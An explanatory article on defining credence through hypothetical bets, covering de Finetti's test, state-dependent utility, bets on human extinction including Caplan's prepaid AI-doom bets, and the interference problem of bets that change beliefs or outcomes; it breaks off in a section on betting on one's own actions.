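# Defining credence by hypothetical bets, and the conditional fallacy

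## How a bet is supposed to define a degree of belief

Credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks it is rather unlikely to rain tomorrow may have a credence of 0.3 that it will. Philosophers disagree about what such a number stands for. On the betting interpretation, a person's credence in a proposition is the rate at which she would bet on it. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently built theories of probability around bets in the late 1920s.

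Nearly all the bets that the interpretation needs are hypothetical, and nobody could collect on some of them, such as a bet on human extinction. The interpretation therefore depends on what a person would do if someone offered her the bet, but the offer might itself change her belief. Philosophers call it the conditional fallacy to define a thing by what would happen under a test while ignoring that the test could change the thing. This problem matters for anyone who states a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, because a hypothetical bet is one of the few things that might give the number a definite meaning.

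Ramsey arrived at bets by ruling out other ways to measure belief, as Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory* (2000). An instrument that measured belief from the body would work, but none exists. Feelings of conviction are also a poor measure, because people often feel nothing about their firmest beliefs. When Gillies cuts a slice of bread, for example, he is nearly certain that it will nourish him and not poison him, but he has no feeling about it. Ramsey was left with measuring a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it, and bets are useful for this because they are actions with numerical odds.

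### A bet on rain

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. The dollar is the stake, and what the buyer pays for the ticket is the price. Ann has a credence of 0.3 in rain. Her expected payoff from the ticket, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by her credences, is 0.3 × $1 + 0.7 × $0, or 30 cents. At a price of 30 cents, she therefore expects to break even whether she buys or sells. At 20 cents she would want to buy, and at 40 cents she would want to sell, with an expected gain of 10 cents either way.

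In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) call a bet fair for a person if she is willing to take either side of it. Her betting rate is the ratio of price to stake in the bets that are fair for her, which for Ann is 0.3. This ratio must be the same for every stake. If Ann's fair price is 30 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains, but is not 3 dollars for one that pays 10, she has no single betting rate for rain.

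This calculation derived the fair price from Ann's credence. The betting interpretation instead defines her credence by the price. If Ann would buy the ticket at any price up to 30 cents and sell it at any price from 30 cents up, then her credence in rain is 0.3. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz compares this with using a balance to assign numbers to mass. One could pick a lump of iron, name it the standard kilogram, and stipulate that a thing has a mass of *n* kilograms if it balances against *n* copies of the lump. Offering Ann the ticket at various prices is like loading the balance, and the stake is the unit of measurement.

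The comparison works only if a second dollar is worth as much to Ann as the first, which is generally not true of people. Gillies proposes keeping the stakes small relative to the person's wealth but large enough that she takes the bet seriously. Someone with savings of £500, for example, should not stake them all on the weather. Ramsey preferred to replace money with utility, a measure of how much a person wants each outcome. Gillies thinks that utility cannot, in practice, be measured satisfactorily, and points out that people can actually make small money bets. De Finetti, for instance, used to have his students name betting rates on Italian football matches.

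### De Finetti's test

A person who wants to profit from a bet has a reason to misstate her rate. Ann will name a low price if she knows that she will be the buyer, and a high price if she knows that she will be the seller. The test that de Finetti (1931) describes in *Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad* removes that knowledge. He imagines a person who has to keep a betting bank on a contest. She sets the price *p* of a ticket that pays one lira if a certain competitor wins. Customers then choose whether to buy or sell at that price, and how many tickets, and she must accept. De Finetti defines the probability of the event according to that person as *p*.

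Gillies illustrates the point with a share dealer. If the dealer knows that a customer wants to sell 100 shares, he will quote a little less than he thinks they are worth. If he knows that the customer wants to buy, he will quote a little more. If he doesn't know which, he does best to quote what he thinks they are worth. Ann also has to quote a price without knowing whether the customer will buy or sell. If she quotes 20 cents for the rain ticket, a customer can buy it from her and leave her with an expected loss of 10 cents. If she quotes 40 cents, a customer can sell it to her and leave her with the same expected loss. Thirty cents is the only price at which she expects to lose nothing whichever the customer chooses.

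De Finetti had another reason for making her trade with anyone. A single bet, he concedes, may reflect a love or fear of risk more than a degree of confidence. But someone who must take bets on many events, in either direction, has to keep her prices consistent. Suppose two Italians are in the contest, and she prices tickets at 0.40 lira on one, 0.20 on the other, and 0.50 on an Italian victory (the numbers are Schwarz's). A customer buys the ticket on an Italian victory for 0.50 and sells her the two separate tickets for 0.60. She must pay out on the joint ticket whatever she collects on the separate ones, so she loses 0.10 no matter who wins. De Finetti calls a person coherent if her prices never expose her to a sure loss of this kind, and he shows that coherent prices obey the laws of probability. A large part of the definition's appeal is that it uses bets both to give credences numbers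 and to explain why those numbers should obey these laws.

But the test reveals Ann's real rate only if she has no idea what the customer will do. Suppose she knows that the customer's own credence in rain is 0.6. She can then quote 55 cents, count on the customer to buy, and expect to make 25 cents on a ticket that she values at 30. The test can also fail when the bettor doesn't know which side of the bet she will get. Rabinowicz and Eriksson describe a bookmaker who makes the bettor agree to take either side and tells her only afterwards which side is hers. Hearing these terms need not change her credence, but she may well suspect that the bookmaker knows more than she does and refuse to bet at the rate that matches her credence.

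De Finetti came to share the worry about strategic answers. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, reports that de Finetti's later work replaced the bookmaker with a version of the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared distance between the number a person states and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If Ann's degree of belief is 0.3 and she states 0.3, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she states 0.55 instead, it rises to about 0.27, and any number other than 0.3 gives her a higher expected penalty. Because she has no opponent to outguess, she has no strategic reason to shade her answer. The method still requires an outcome that someone can observe and a penalty that she can pay.

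### Defining credence and measuring it

Credence has been linked to betting in several ways. The strongest claim defines a person's credence by the bets she actually makes and refuses. Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this the actualist version of the betting interpretation. They find it less plausible than the dispositionalist version, on which her credence depends on how she is disposed to bet, whether or not she ever gets the chance. Jackson notes in *The Cognitive Science of Credence* that Ramsey and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey held only that bets measure credence. In the same sense, a thermometer measures the temperature of soup, but the soup had a temperature before anyone put the thermometer in, and a bad thermometer gives a wrong reading.

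A measurement differs from a definition in that it can be wrong. If a metal rod defines the metre, nobody can discover that the rod is too short. In the same way, if betting rates define credence, they cannot misrepresent it. Suppose a woman hates gambling and turns down every bet at every price. By the definition, she has no credence in anything. If bets only measure credence, she has credences like everyone else, and the bets have failed to measure them.

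Scholars disagree about whether de Finetti meant bets to define credence or only to measure it. Jackson counts him among those who reduce credence to betting behaviour. Berkovitz argues that he meant to measure credence, not to define it in the philosopher's sense. He notes that de Finetti wrote of using observable decisions to test opinions that we cannot observe directly, and argues that de Finetti's worries about risk and scheming bookmakers would make no sense if the bet defined credence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson say that de Finetti wavered, and his 1931 essay supports them. There he sets out to measure the confidence that a person feels, but a page later he introduces her probability "by definition" as the price she names.

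The dispute hardly matters for rain, because Ann can bet on rain and her credence will nearly always be the same on both views. It matters a great deal when the test fails, as it does for a proposition on which nobody can bet. If bets only measure credence, someone can still have a credence in that proposition, just as a place that no thermometer can reach still has a temperature. But if bets define credence, we have to find a bet for the proposition or admit that a credence in it has no meaning.

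Few philosophers now defend the definition in its plain form. Schwarz calls it indefensible, and Jackson thinks bets may be a useful but imperfect guide to people's credences. She says many epistemologists now simply think of credence as something like confidence. This is probably closer to how people ordinarily think of it. But it leaves open what makes Ann's confidence 0.3 rather than 0.25, a question the betting definition answered.

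### From actual bets to hypothetical ones

The actualist version fails because people have opinions about many things on which they never bet, such as whether the shop on the corner is open or whether a bridge will hold. If credence were actual betting behaviour, they would have no credence in any of these. Even an actual bet does not show a person's exact rate. When Ann pays 30 cents for the rain ticket, she shows at most that her rate is no lower than 0.3. To show that it is exactly 0.3, she would also have to turn down the ticket at every higher price and show that she was willing to sell it at 30 cents, and hardly anyone does this.

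So defenders of the interpretation moved from what a person does to what she would do. Similarly, the lump of iron has its mass even while it lies unweighed in a drawer. It is enough that it would balance against the standard if someone put the two on a scale. De Finetti also allowed for this. Berkovitz quotes him as requiring experiments that are "at least conceptually feasible", on the behaviour of a real or hypothetical individual. The truth of a statement about Ann's credence then depends on a counterfactual, a conditional about what would be the case if something were so.

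Philosophers usually evaluate counterfactuals by an account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Suppose a dry match is still in its box. The sentence "if somebody had struck this match, it would have lit" then has an if-clause, or antecedent, that is false in the actual world. The counterfactual is true if the match lights in the worlds where somebody strikes it and as little else as possible is different. Worlds where somebody drops the match in a puddle before striking it don't count, because they differ from the actual world more than they need to.

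In Ann's case, the relevant worlds are those in which someone offers her the rain ticket and as much as possible stays the same, including the forecast, the clouds and her bank balance. If in those worlds she buys at prices up to 30 cents and sells at prices from 30 cents up, her betting rate is 0.3, even though nobody ever makes the offer. Small additions to the antecedent can change the answer. Ann would perhaps buy the ticket at 25 cents if someone offered it to her, but refuse it if a meteorologist did. Both counterfactuals can be true, because the seller in the closest worlds with an offer is not a meteorologist. If the antecedent could not come true without large changes elsewhere, even the closest worlds in which it holds are very different from the actual one.

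Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a case, which Jackson retells, in which a Zen monk gazes at a mountain across a valley. He believes that it is Everest and not K2, but he has no preferences, so no bet attracts him at any price. A defender of the definition can reply that the monk would bet if he cared about money. Perhaps he would, but a monk who cares about money is a different sort of man, and the defender still has to show that his bets reveal what the actual, indifferent monk believes. Rabinowicz and Eriksson generalize the warning: the more outlandish the idealization, the more doubtful it becomes that we can learn what credence is from betting rates. They are thinking partly of bets on one's own future actions, where the defender may have to suppose that the bettor forgets the bet before she acts.

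In its best form, the definition requires a bet to be payable, meaning that somebody can settle it and pay the winner. We take this for granted when the bet is about rain. De Finetti, according to Berkovitz, assigned probabilities only to events that people can verify. Nobody can settle a bet on anything else. Gillies accepts betting as a reasonable measure in many cases but makes an exception for universal scientific laws. A bet on extinction is a problem for a different reason, because nobody would be left to collect. The offer must also not change the belief. Ramsey doubted this, remarking that proposing a bet may alter a person's opinion. To "bet at rate *p*" is to be willing to take either side at that rate. The definition is then that a person's credence in a proposition A is *p* if and only if she would bet on A at rate *p*, were someone to offer her a payable bet on A.

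## Why a real bet on extinction does not reveal credence

Ann's bet on rain depended on a dollar being worth about as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Suppose instead that she lives off a vegetable farm and bets on a drought. After a drought she would need every dollar for food and loan payments, while after a good summer another dollar would only add to her savings. She will therefore pay more for a ticket that pays out in a drought than her credence alone would justify, as people do when they insure a harvest. Economists call it state-dependent utility when the same prize is worth more or less to a person depending on which event occurs. Extinction is the extreme case, because money is worth nothing to anyone afterwards.

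### How the value of money changes the betting rate

Let *p* be Ann's credence in some event A, and suppose that a dollar is worth *k* times as much to her if A happens as if it doesn't. She can buy a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, at a price of *q* dollars, and all the money changes hands after the fact. If A happens, she gains 1 − *q* dollars, each worth *k* to her. If it doesn't, she loses *q* dollars, each worth 1. The price is fair when her expected gain equals her expected loss:

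*pk*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*

Solving for *q* gives her betting rate:

*q* = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

As before, the stake has to be small. The formula is simpler in terms of odds: her betting odds, *q*/(1 − *q*), are the odds that match her credence, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *k*. Here is what happens to her rate if her credence is 0.2 throughout:

| *k* | Example | Betting rate |
|---|---|---|
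| 1 | Rain, which doesn't affect what money is worth to her | 0.20 |
| 5 | A drought that leaves her short of money | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | An inheritance that makes her rich | 0.024 |
| 0 | Human extinction | 0 |

An observer who sees only the rate cannot work back to the credence. A rate of 0.20 fits a credence of 0.2 if *k* is 1, a credence of 0.5 if *k* is 0.25, and a credence of 0.05 if *k* is 4.75. Baccelli (2019) gives a short general proof in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Suppose a person maximizes expected utility and gives every possible state of the world a probability above 0. We can replace her probabilities with any others that are all above 0 and multiply her utilities in each state by the old probability divided by the new one. The two changes cancel out, so she makes exactly the same choices.

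Baccelli also retells an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in which an event A determines the exchange rate between dollars and euros. Suppose that a dollar will buy one euro if A happens and half a euro if it doesn't. A woman is indifferent between getting a dollar if A happens and getting a dollar if it doesn't, so her betting rate in dollars is 1/2. In euros, she is indifferent between one euro if A happens and half a euro if it doesn't, so her betting rate is 1/3. The two rates differ even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything, so if betting rates define credence, the definition has to specify a currency.

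With extinction, *k* is 0 and the formula gives a rate of 0 for every credence below 1. Ann will pay nothing for a ticket that pays out when she and everyone else are dead. She will happily sell such tickets at any price above 0, since she will never miss the money she owes on them. This is so whether she thinks extinction has one chance in a thousand or 999. (If she is certain of extinction, the formula gives 0/0: no money will ever matter to her, and every price is as good as any other.)

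Our definition of credence requires a payable bet, but the payment must also be worth something to Ann. A computer could keep running after the last person died and transfer her winnings to her account on schedule, yet her rate would still be 0 because the money would be worthless to her. This is why philosophers who imagine a bookmaker outside the world usually imagine winnings that she could enjoy. One might reply that Ann is disposed to bet at 0.2 all along and that the worthless prize only hides this disposition, but her behaviour gives us no reason to choose 0.2 over 0.9.

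De Finetti's later method, the penalty on stated probabilities, has the same defect. Tsakas (2025) shows this in *Belief identification by proxy* for a person who doesn't mind risk. If she states *r*, her expected loss is proportional to *pk*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which is smallest when *r* = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*), her betting rate. Ann, whose credence in a drought is 0.2, would state 0.56. If the event were extinction, she would state 0. Tsakas adds that almost every method economists use to elicit beliefs amounts to a choice between bets, and so has this problem.

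The wrong probabilities, paired with the wrong utilities, still predict every bet correctly, and some theorists have concluded that the problem doesn't matter. But people often want to know a credence for purposes other than predicting bets. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of an investor who asks a property expert where house prices are going. She wants to use the expert's opinion for her own decision, and doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house. People who ask a scientist for a probability of extinction are in the same position.

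### Aumann's letter to Savage

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published the theory that economists still mostly use to infer probabilities from choices. In it, a person chooses between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If her preferences obey Savage's axioms, she chooses as if maximizing expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler (1991) let utility depend on events within Savage's framework, and the probabilities were no longer unique.

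The game theorist Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter of 8 January 1971, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in 1987. Aumann's example was a man whose wife is gravely ill. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) fills in the details. Mrs. Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure. She wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so she has a decision theorist offer him bets on the outcome.

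Suppose Mr. Smith thinks that the operation is as likely to fail as to succeed. If grief would halve the value to him of everything money can buy, then *k* is 1/2 for a bet on failure, and his betting rate is 1/3. If nothing would matter to him without her, then *k* and his betting rate are both 0. The theorist will then tell Mrs. Smith that her husband is certain she will live, and she may well go ahead with the operation as a result.

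In both cases Mr. Smith obeys all of Savage's axioms, so the theorist gets no warning that the method has failed. Baccelli contrasts these cases with a husband whom bereavement would make more cautious about money, and another who would renounce the world and prefer less money to more. Their choices violate one of the axioms, so the theorist can at least detect the failure.

The error can be large. In Tsakas's variant, the husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. His wife will pay at most $10,000 for a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An insurer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she gives him a 90 percent chance of recovery. But her choice fits a credence of 10 percent in his recovery equally well, if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is healthy as when he is paralysed.

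Savage answered Aumann that a consequence should include everything the person cares about. Mr. Smith is then choosing between outcomes like "$50 and my wife is alive" and "$50 and my wife is dead", and there is no reason why these should have the same utility. But Savage's method needs acts that deliver the same consequence in every state, including one that gives Mr. Smith "$50 and my wife is alive" even if the operation kills her. Savage was prepared to consider consequences that could not occur, but he admitted that the problem was serious and wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

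Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, show what this demands of people, using Savage's example of a man making an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl and the sixth may be rotten. The theory requires an act that yields a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. The cook can perhaps imagine such a miracle, but he also has to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside the omelets he could really make. Extinction requires a larger miracle, because Ann would have to consider an act that, in the state where everyone is dead, gives her $50 and a living world to spend it in, and say how much she would give up for it.

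If she can do this, she has told us something about what she values, but not by betting, since nobody could offer her the act. *States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) raises a similar worry about Savage's framework in general. Specifying states fully enough to resolve all uncertainty can undermine the assumption that preferences are observable.

### Paying the pessimist in advance

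People do bet on the end of the world. Since the prize would be worthless afterwards, they pay it in advance. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet between Bryan Caplan, an economist who scoffs at the idea that AI will wipe out humanity, and Greg Colburn, who takes the idea seriously. Caplan has paid Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. If it has ended, Colburn will have had the extra money to spend beforehand. Caplan made a bet on the same terms in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will destroy humanity. The world counts as having ended only if no biological humans are left on the surface of the Earth, so Colburn still loses if a disaster kills nearly everyone.

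Let *p* now be Colburn's credence that the world will end in time. Let *r* be his real interest rate, meaning the yearly return above inflation that would make him indifferent between money now and money later if he were sure that the world would go on. After *t* years, the $250 he has received is equivalent to 250(1 + *r*)^*t* dollars. He expects to owe $500 with a probability of 1 − *p*. He breaks even when

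250(1 + *r*)^*t* = 500(1 − *p*), or *p* = 1 − 0.5(1 + *r*)^*t*

The bet is good for him if his credence is above this number, and he should refuse it if his credence is below. So a prepaid bet, unlike a ticket that pays after extinction, can be worth taking for a pessimist but not for an optimist.

But the break-even point depends heavily on *r*. Over 3.6 years, roughly the length of the bet, it is 0.50 if *r* is zero, 0.40 at 5 percent, 0.30 at 10 percent and 0.04 at 20 percent. Someone with a credence of 0.35 should turn Caplan down if her real interest rate is 5 percent and accept if it is 10. The interest rate matters even more in longer bets. Caplan reckons that the 2017 bet would double his money in 12 years. Over that time, the break-even point falls from 0.50 at zero interest to 0.29 at 3 percent and 0.10 at 5 percent. At 6 percent, even someone certain that the world will survive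 should take the money.

The bet reveals even less about credence when bank loans are available, because a loan has the same structure. The borrower gets money now and never repays it if the world ends. Doubling in 3.6 years amounts to about 21 percent a year above inflation. If a bank will lend to Colburn at 8 percent, the loan leaves him better off than the bet if the world survives and just as well off if it doesn't, whatever his credence. A convinced pessimist with good credit should therefore turn Caplan down and borrow from the bank. Caplan's acceptance of the bet doesn't reveal his credence either. Had he left his $250 in an investment fund, extinction would have wiped out that investment too. As long as he trusts Colburn to pay, moving the money into the bet gives him a better return if the world survives and leaves him no worse off if it doesn't. He could accept the bet even if he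 thought extinction quite likely, so we know that he doesn't think so from his statements rather than from the bet.

Prepayment makes the value of money after extinction irrelevant, but state-dependent utility is still a problem because the bet depends on what money will be worth to Colburn if he survives. He may believe that AI will make everybody rich if it doesn't kill them. If he expects a dollar in 2030 to be worth half as much to him as a dollar today, he breaks even at a credence of 0 in extinction. If he expects AI to take his job and leave him poor, repaying $500 will hurt more, and he needs a credence well above 0.5 to break even.

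Like any single bet, Colburn's shows at most whether his credence is above or below a threshold, and small credences would make only a tiny difference to the repayment. A credence of 0.02 in extinction before 2030 raises the yearly interest a person should be willing to pay by only about 0.6 percentage points, which nobody could distinguish from the effect of slight impatience.

Caplan remarks that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This objection has some force against people who are nearly certain of doom, but very little against someone with a credence of 0.2. If she borrows a dollar at 5 percent for 3.6 years, she has a 0.8 probability of surviving to owe $1.19, so her expected repayment is 95 cents. She would gain 5 cents in expectation, and would probably have to live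 with the debt.

### Preferences that no choice could show

If betting rates depend on both credence and the value of money, an obvious remedy is to measure the value of money separately and divide it out. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed doing this with hypothetical preferences, by having a person rank acts on the supposition that the states had specified probabilities, whatever she herself believed. Baccelli reports that this doesn't make her credences unique, and focuses on a stronger theorem by Karni and Schmeidler, which allows the specified probabilities to differ between the options she compares.

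Mr. Smith is again the example, in the version where grief would halve the value of money to him. The theorist learns from his ordinary bets that his betting rate on failure is 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2. She then describes situations to him and has him rank them. The best is "$100 and your wife lives" and the worst is "$0 and your wife dies". Suppose he thinks "$0 and your wife lives" is exactly as good as a 98 percent chance of the best and a 2 percent chance of the worst. Its utility is then 0.98 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so $100 adds 0.02 if she lives. Suppose he also thinks "$100 and your wife dies" is as good as a 1 percent chance of the best and a 99 percent chance of the worst. Then $100 adds 0.01 if she dies, which is half as much, so *k* is 1/2. Dividing his betting odds by *k* gives even odds. The theorist can now tell Mrs. Smith, correctly, that his credence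 in failure is 0.5.

These rankings did not depend on his own opinion of the operation, because the theorist stated all the chances. The two sets of preferences must also be consistent, so if he prefers more money to less in a given state when he bets, he must also prefer it when he ranks the described situations. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) gives a related theorem, which derives both a probability and a state-dependent utility from hypothetical preferences conditional on events.

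According to Baccelli, when two of these situations have the same stated chances, Mr. Smith's preference between them can stand for a counterfactual choice, the one he would make if he believed those chances. But the method also requires him to compare "$100 and your wife lives" with "$0 and your wife dies". To choose between these, he would have to be certain both that she was alive and that she was dead. Baccelli calls this an impossible choice. Nobody could make it under any circumstances, whereas Ann could have made her hypothetical bet on rain if somebody had offered it.

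He argues that every complete solution will have to go beyond choices in some such way. If his wife's death only scales Mr. Smith's utility for money up or down, different pairs of credence and utility predict the same choices, so no choice can decide between them. If his attitude to money changes more radically, his preferences in the various states may have too little in common for anyone to compare them using bets. Baccelli imagines a person who likes money in some states and dislikes it in others, and whose appetite for risk also varies. He knows of no theorem that could derive her credence from her choices alone.

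Baccelli qualifies this in a later paper, where he shows that choices can sometimes reveal the beliefs of people who do not maximize expected utility. For instance, some people may have a set of probabilities in mind and judge every bet by the least favourable one. They in effect use different probabilities for different bets, so a single adjustment of their utilities cannot always cancel out a change in their probabilities. The result requires that the set be rich enough and that the value of money in a state not vary with the bet. He still thinks that observing choices cannot solve the problem for people who do maximize expected utility. He also assumes throughout that there is no state in which the person is indifferent to every prize, and says that these methods make no significant progress with such states.

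Extinction is such a state, and hypothetical preferences only partly solve the problem. Decision theorists call an event null for a person if she doesn't care what she receives should it happen. Savage gave every null event a probability of 0. As Baccelli points out, an event can be null because she is sure that it won't happen, or because nothing she could receive would matter to her if it did. The theorist can use Ann's hypothetical preferences to distinguish these cases. She will say that extinction with $100 in her account is no better than extinction without it, so the theorist will learn that her betting rate of 0 doesn't show that she thinks extinction impossible. But to get her credence, the theorist would have to divide odds of 0 by a *k* of 0, which is undefined. Baccelli accepts that the method cannot identify credences in such events.

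Drèze found a different solution for cases in which the bettor can influence the event. Suppose we want to know an archer's credence that he will hit a target. Paying him for a miss gives him a reason to miss on purpose, which normally spoils the bet as a measure of credence. Drèze saw that we can also learn about the archer's utilities from this behaviour. We offer him one prize for a hit and another for a miss, and raise the prize for a miss until he is about to start missing deliberately. At that point he is equally happy with either result. We then add $1 to the prize for a hit. If we must add $2 to the prize for a miss to bring him back to the switching point, a dollar is worth twice as much to him after a hit as after a miss, and we can correct his betting rate accordingly. This assumes that aiming to miss takes him no more effort than aiming to hit.

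Drèze concluded that a subjective probability has a precise definition "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker". This is odd for a theory of belief, since most of our opinions are about things we can't influence. For example, Mr. Smith is not operating on his wife, and Ann has no say in whether humanity survives. Even if she did, no prize paid after extinction could tempt her, so the theorist would have no useful incentive to vary.

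Tsakas also mentions a method that Karni proposed in 1999. If there is a limit to how much utility a person can get from money in any state, the number she reports comes closer to her true credence as the rewards grow. The experimenter therefore needs either a vast budget or imaginary money. Neither would help with extinction, because a large reward is worth no more than a small one to someone who is dead.

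### Beliefs by proxy

The method that Tsakas published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 needs no impossible choices and no influence over the event. It gets at a person's belief about one thing by asking about another, which he calls a proxy. In his main example the paralysed husband is eligible for a drug trial. His wife knows that he has a 50 percent chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo, but she doesn't know which. Tsakas makes four assumptions:

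- Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had.
- If she learned that he had the placebo, her credence in his recovery would be what it was before the trial came up.
- She accepts that his chance of getting the drug is 50 percent.
- She thinks that the drug makes a difference, so that his recovery would be evidence that he had it.

She then says how likely she thinks it is that he had the drug, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he stays paralysed. The experimenter scores her answers for accuracy with something like de Finetti's penalty, but the first answer counts only if he recovers, and the second only if he doesn't. Money may be worth far more to her in one outcome than in the other, but within each outcome it is worth the same whether he had the drug or the placebo. Its value therefore multiplies all her possible penalties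 for that answer by the same number, so she does best by reporting her actual credences.

Say she answers 0.80 and 0.40. Let *s* be her overall credence that he will recover, given that he is in the trial. Since her credence that he gets the drug is 0.50, we have

0.80*s* + 0.40(1 − *s*) = 0.50

so *s* is 0.25. Multiplying through gives her credence in each combination:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
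|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If he had the placebo, his chance of recovery is 0.05 out of 0.50, or 0.10. By the second assumption, this was her credence before anyone mentioned a trial, and the insurer mistook it for 0.90.

The method still rests on assumptions that her choices can't test, including the first three on the list. Only the fourth is testable, and only if we grant the first. But it is much more plausible that she doesn't care about the treatment once she knows the result than that she doesn't care about the result. An experimenter can also look for the proxy that makes the assumptions easiest to believe. If there is no trial, a gene that half of all men carry may work, or a prediction from a doctor who has a 50 percent chance of being a charlatan. Tsakas thinks that a suitable proxy is nearly always available. He prefers to say that the method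 measures an actual belief, but notes that someone who thinks credence needs a definition could use the same procedure to define it.

Suppose that a large asteroid is heading for Earth and nobody has yet determined what it is made of. Half of all such asteroids are iron and half are stone, and Ann thinks an iron one is more likely to kill everyone. We ask her how likely it is that the asteroid is iron, supposing that humanity survives, and reward her for accuracy if it does. She answers 0.45, and the method works for this question. We then ask her the same question, supposing that humanity dies out, but we can reward that answer only if she is dead. With *k* at 0, every answer is equally good for her. She may answer honestly, but she has no incentive to, so we again have to take her word for it.

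The calculation can't be finished without that answer, which we can call *a*. Her credence in extinction, *p*, has to satisfy *ap* + 0.45(1 − *p*) = 0.50, so *p* is 0.05 / (*a* − 0.45). That makes *p* 0.1 if *a* is 0.95, 0.2 if *a* is 0.70, and 0.5 if *a* is 0.55. Paying her in advance doesn't help either. She would get the same advance whether the asteroid was iron or stone, and she would repay money only if the world survived, so under any such contract she ends up with the same amount whether iron or stone kills her.

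Tsakas's theorem assumes that there are no null events. In a footnote he extends it to people for whom some events are null, but he infers from their preferences which events have nonzero probability. Applied to Ann, this method would assign extinction zero probability, repeating Savage's mistake about the devastated husband.

Still, her one rewarded answer sets a lower limit on her credence in extinction. Because *a* can't be greater than 1, that credence must be at least 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. She takes survival to be evidence against iron, which she could not do if her credence in extinction were zero. The limit depends on her accepting that half of such asteroids are iron, and a bet couldn't confirm that she does. If we offered her a simple bet on iron, she would care about the money only if she lived, so her betting rate would be 0.45.

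## How the offer of a bet can change the belief it tests

A ticket on rain avoids the problem with a ticket on extinction, but it can still misrepresent Ann's credence, because offering her the ticket may change that credence. Ramsey suggested in 1926, in a passage that Rabinowicz and Eriksson quote, that proposing a bet might unavoidably change a person's opinion. He compared this to a problem in measuring an electric field. A physicist can find the field's strength at a point by putting a charge there and measuring the force on it. But if there is metal nearby, the new charge will attract or repel the charges in the metal, and their movement will change the field the physicist wanted to measure.

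Physicists avoid this problem by using a very small test charge. A small stake sometimes helps with bets too, since Ann is unlikely to change her plans for a cent. It helps less when she learns something from the offer. If a neighbour who has just seen the forecast is keen to sell her even a one-cent ticket on rain, she has a reason to reconsider how likely rain is.

Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, turn Ramsey's remark into a general argument. Whether Ann would buy the ticket depends on how likely she would think rain was once she had the chance to buy. If she learns from evidence in the standard way, this is her present credence in rain on the supposition that she gets the chance, which may differ from her present credence in rain. Her decision also depends on how she thinks buying the ticket would affect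 the probability of rain. Buying this ticket would have no effect, but some bets greatly affect the event they are about. The hypothetical bet therefore reveals the credence Ann would have if she could bet, whereas the betting interpretation was supposed to give the credence she has. Eriksson and Rabinowicz call this the interference problem. Unlike the problem of the Zen monk, who didn't care about winning, it can arise even if Ann is fully rational and values money as the theorist assumes.

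### Bets that change the outcome

Suppose Ann's credence that she will be asleep by midnight is 0.95. If $100 depended on it, she might lie awake trying to fall asleep, and she would put her chances at only 0.6. She would then pay no more than $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she is asleep by midnight. A bet can also affect its outcome by changing the bettor's mood. Rabinowicz and Eriksson give the example of a bet that you will be happy next week. Worrying that you will lose, or regretting the bet, may make you less happy, while feeling sure of winning may make you happier. An observer who doesn't know which effect the bettor expects can't correct for it.

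A bet that Ann will still be awake at midnight raises a different problem, because she can stay awake on purpose. Her credence that she will be awake is only 0.05. But if someone offers her a $20 ticket that pays $100 if she is awake, she can buy it and make a pot of coffee. She then accepts a betting rate of 0.2, four times her credence, without making a mistake.

### Betting on one's own actions

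The problem is worse for actions fully under a person's control, because there may be no single rate at which she would bet on them. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that her readiness to bet on such an act depends on how much she would gain and not on the odds. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs the argument with numbers, which we can apply to Ann.

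Ann is deciding whether to go to a party, and staying at home is worth $4 more to her than going. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she goes. If she buys it and goes, she gains $5 on the ticket, which is more than the $4 she loses by not staying at home, so she does both. A ticket that costs $4 and pays $6 if she goes has the same ratio of price to payout, but she would gain only $2 on it, so she turns it down and stays at home. If Ann had a betting rate for going to the party, she would have treated the two tickets alike.

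| Price | Stake | Ratio | Net gain if she buys and goes | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 0.67 | $2 | No |
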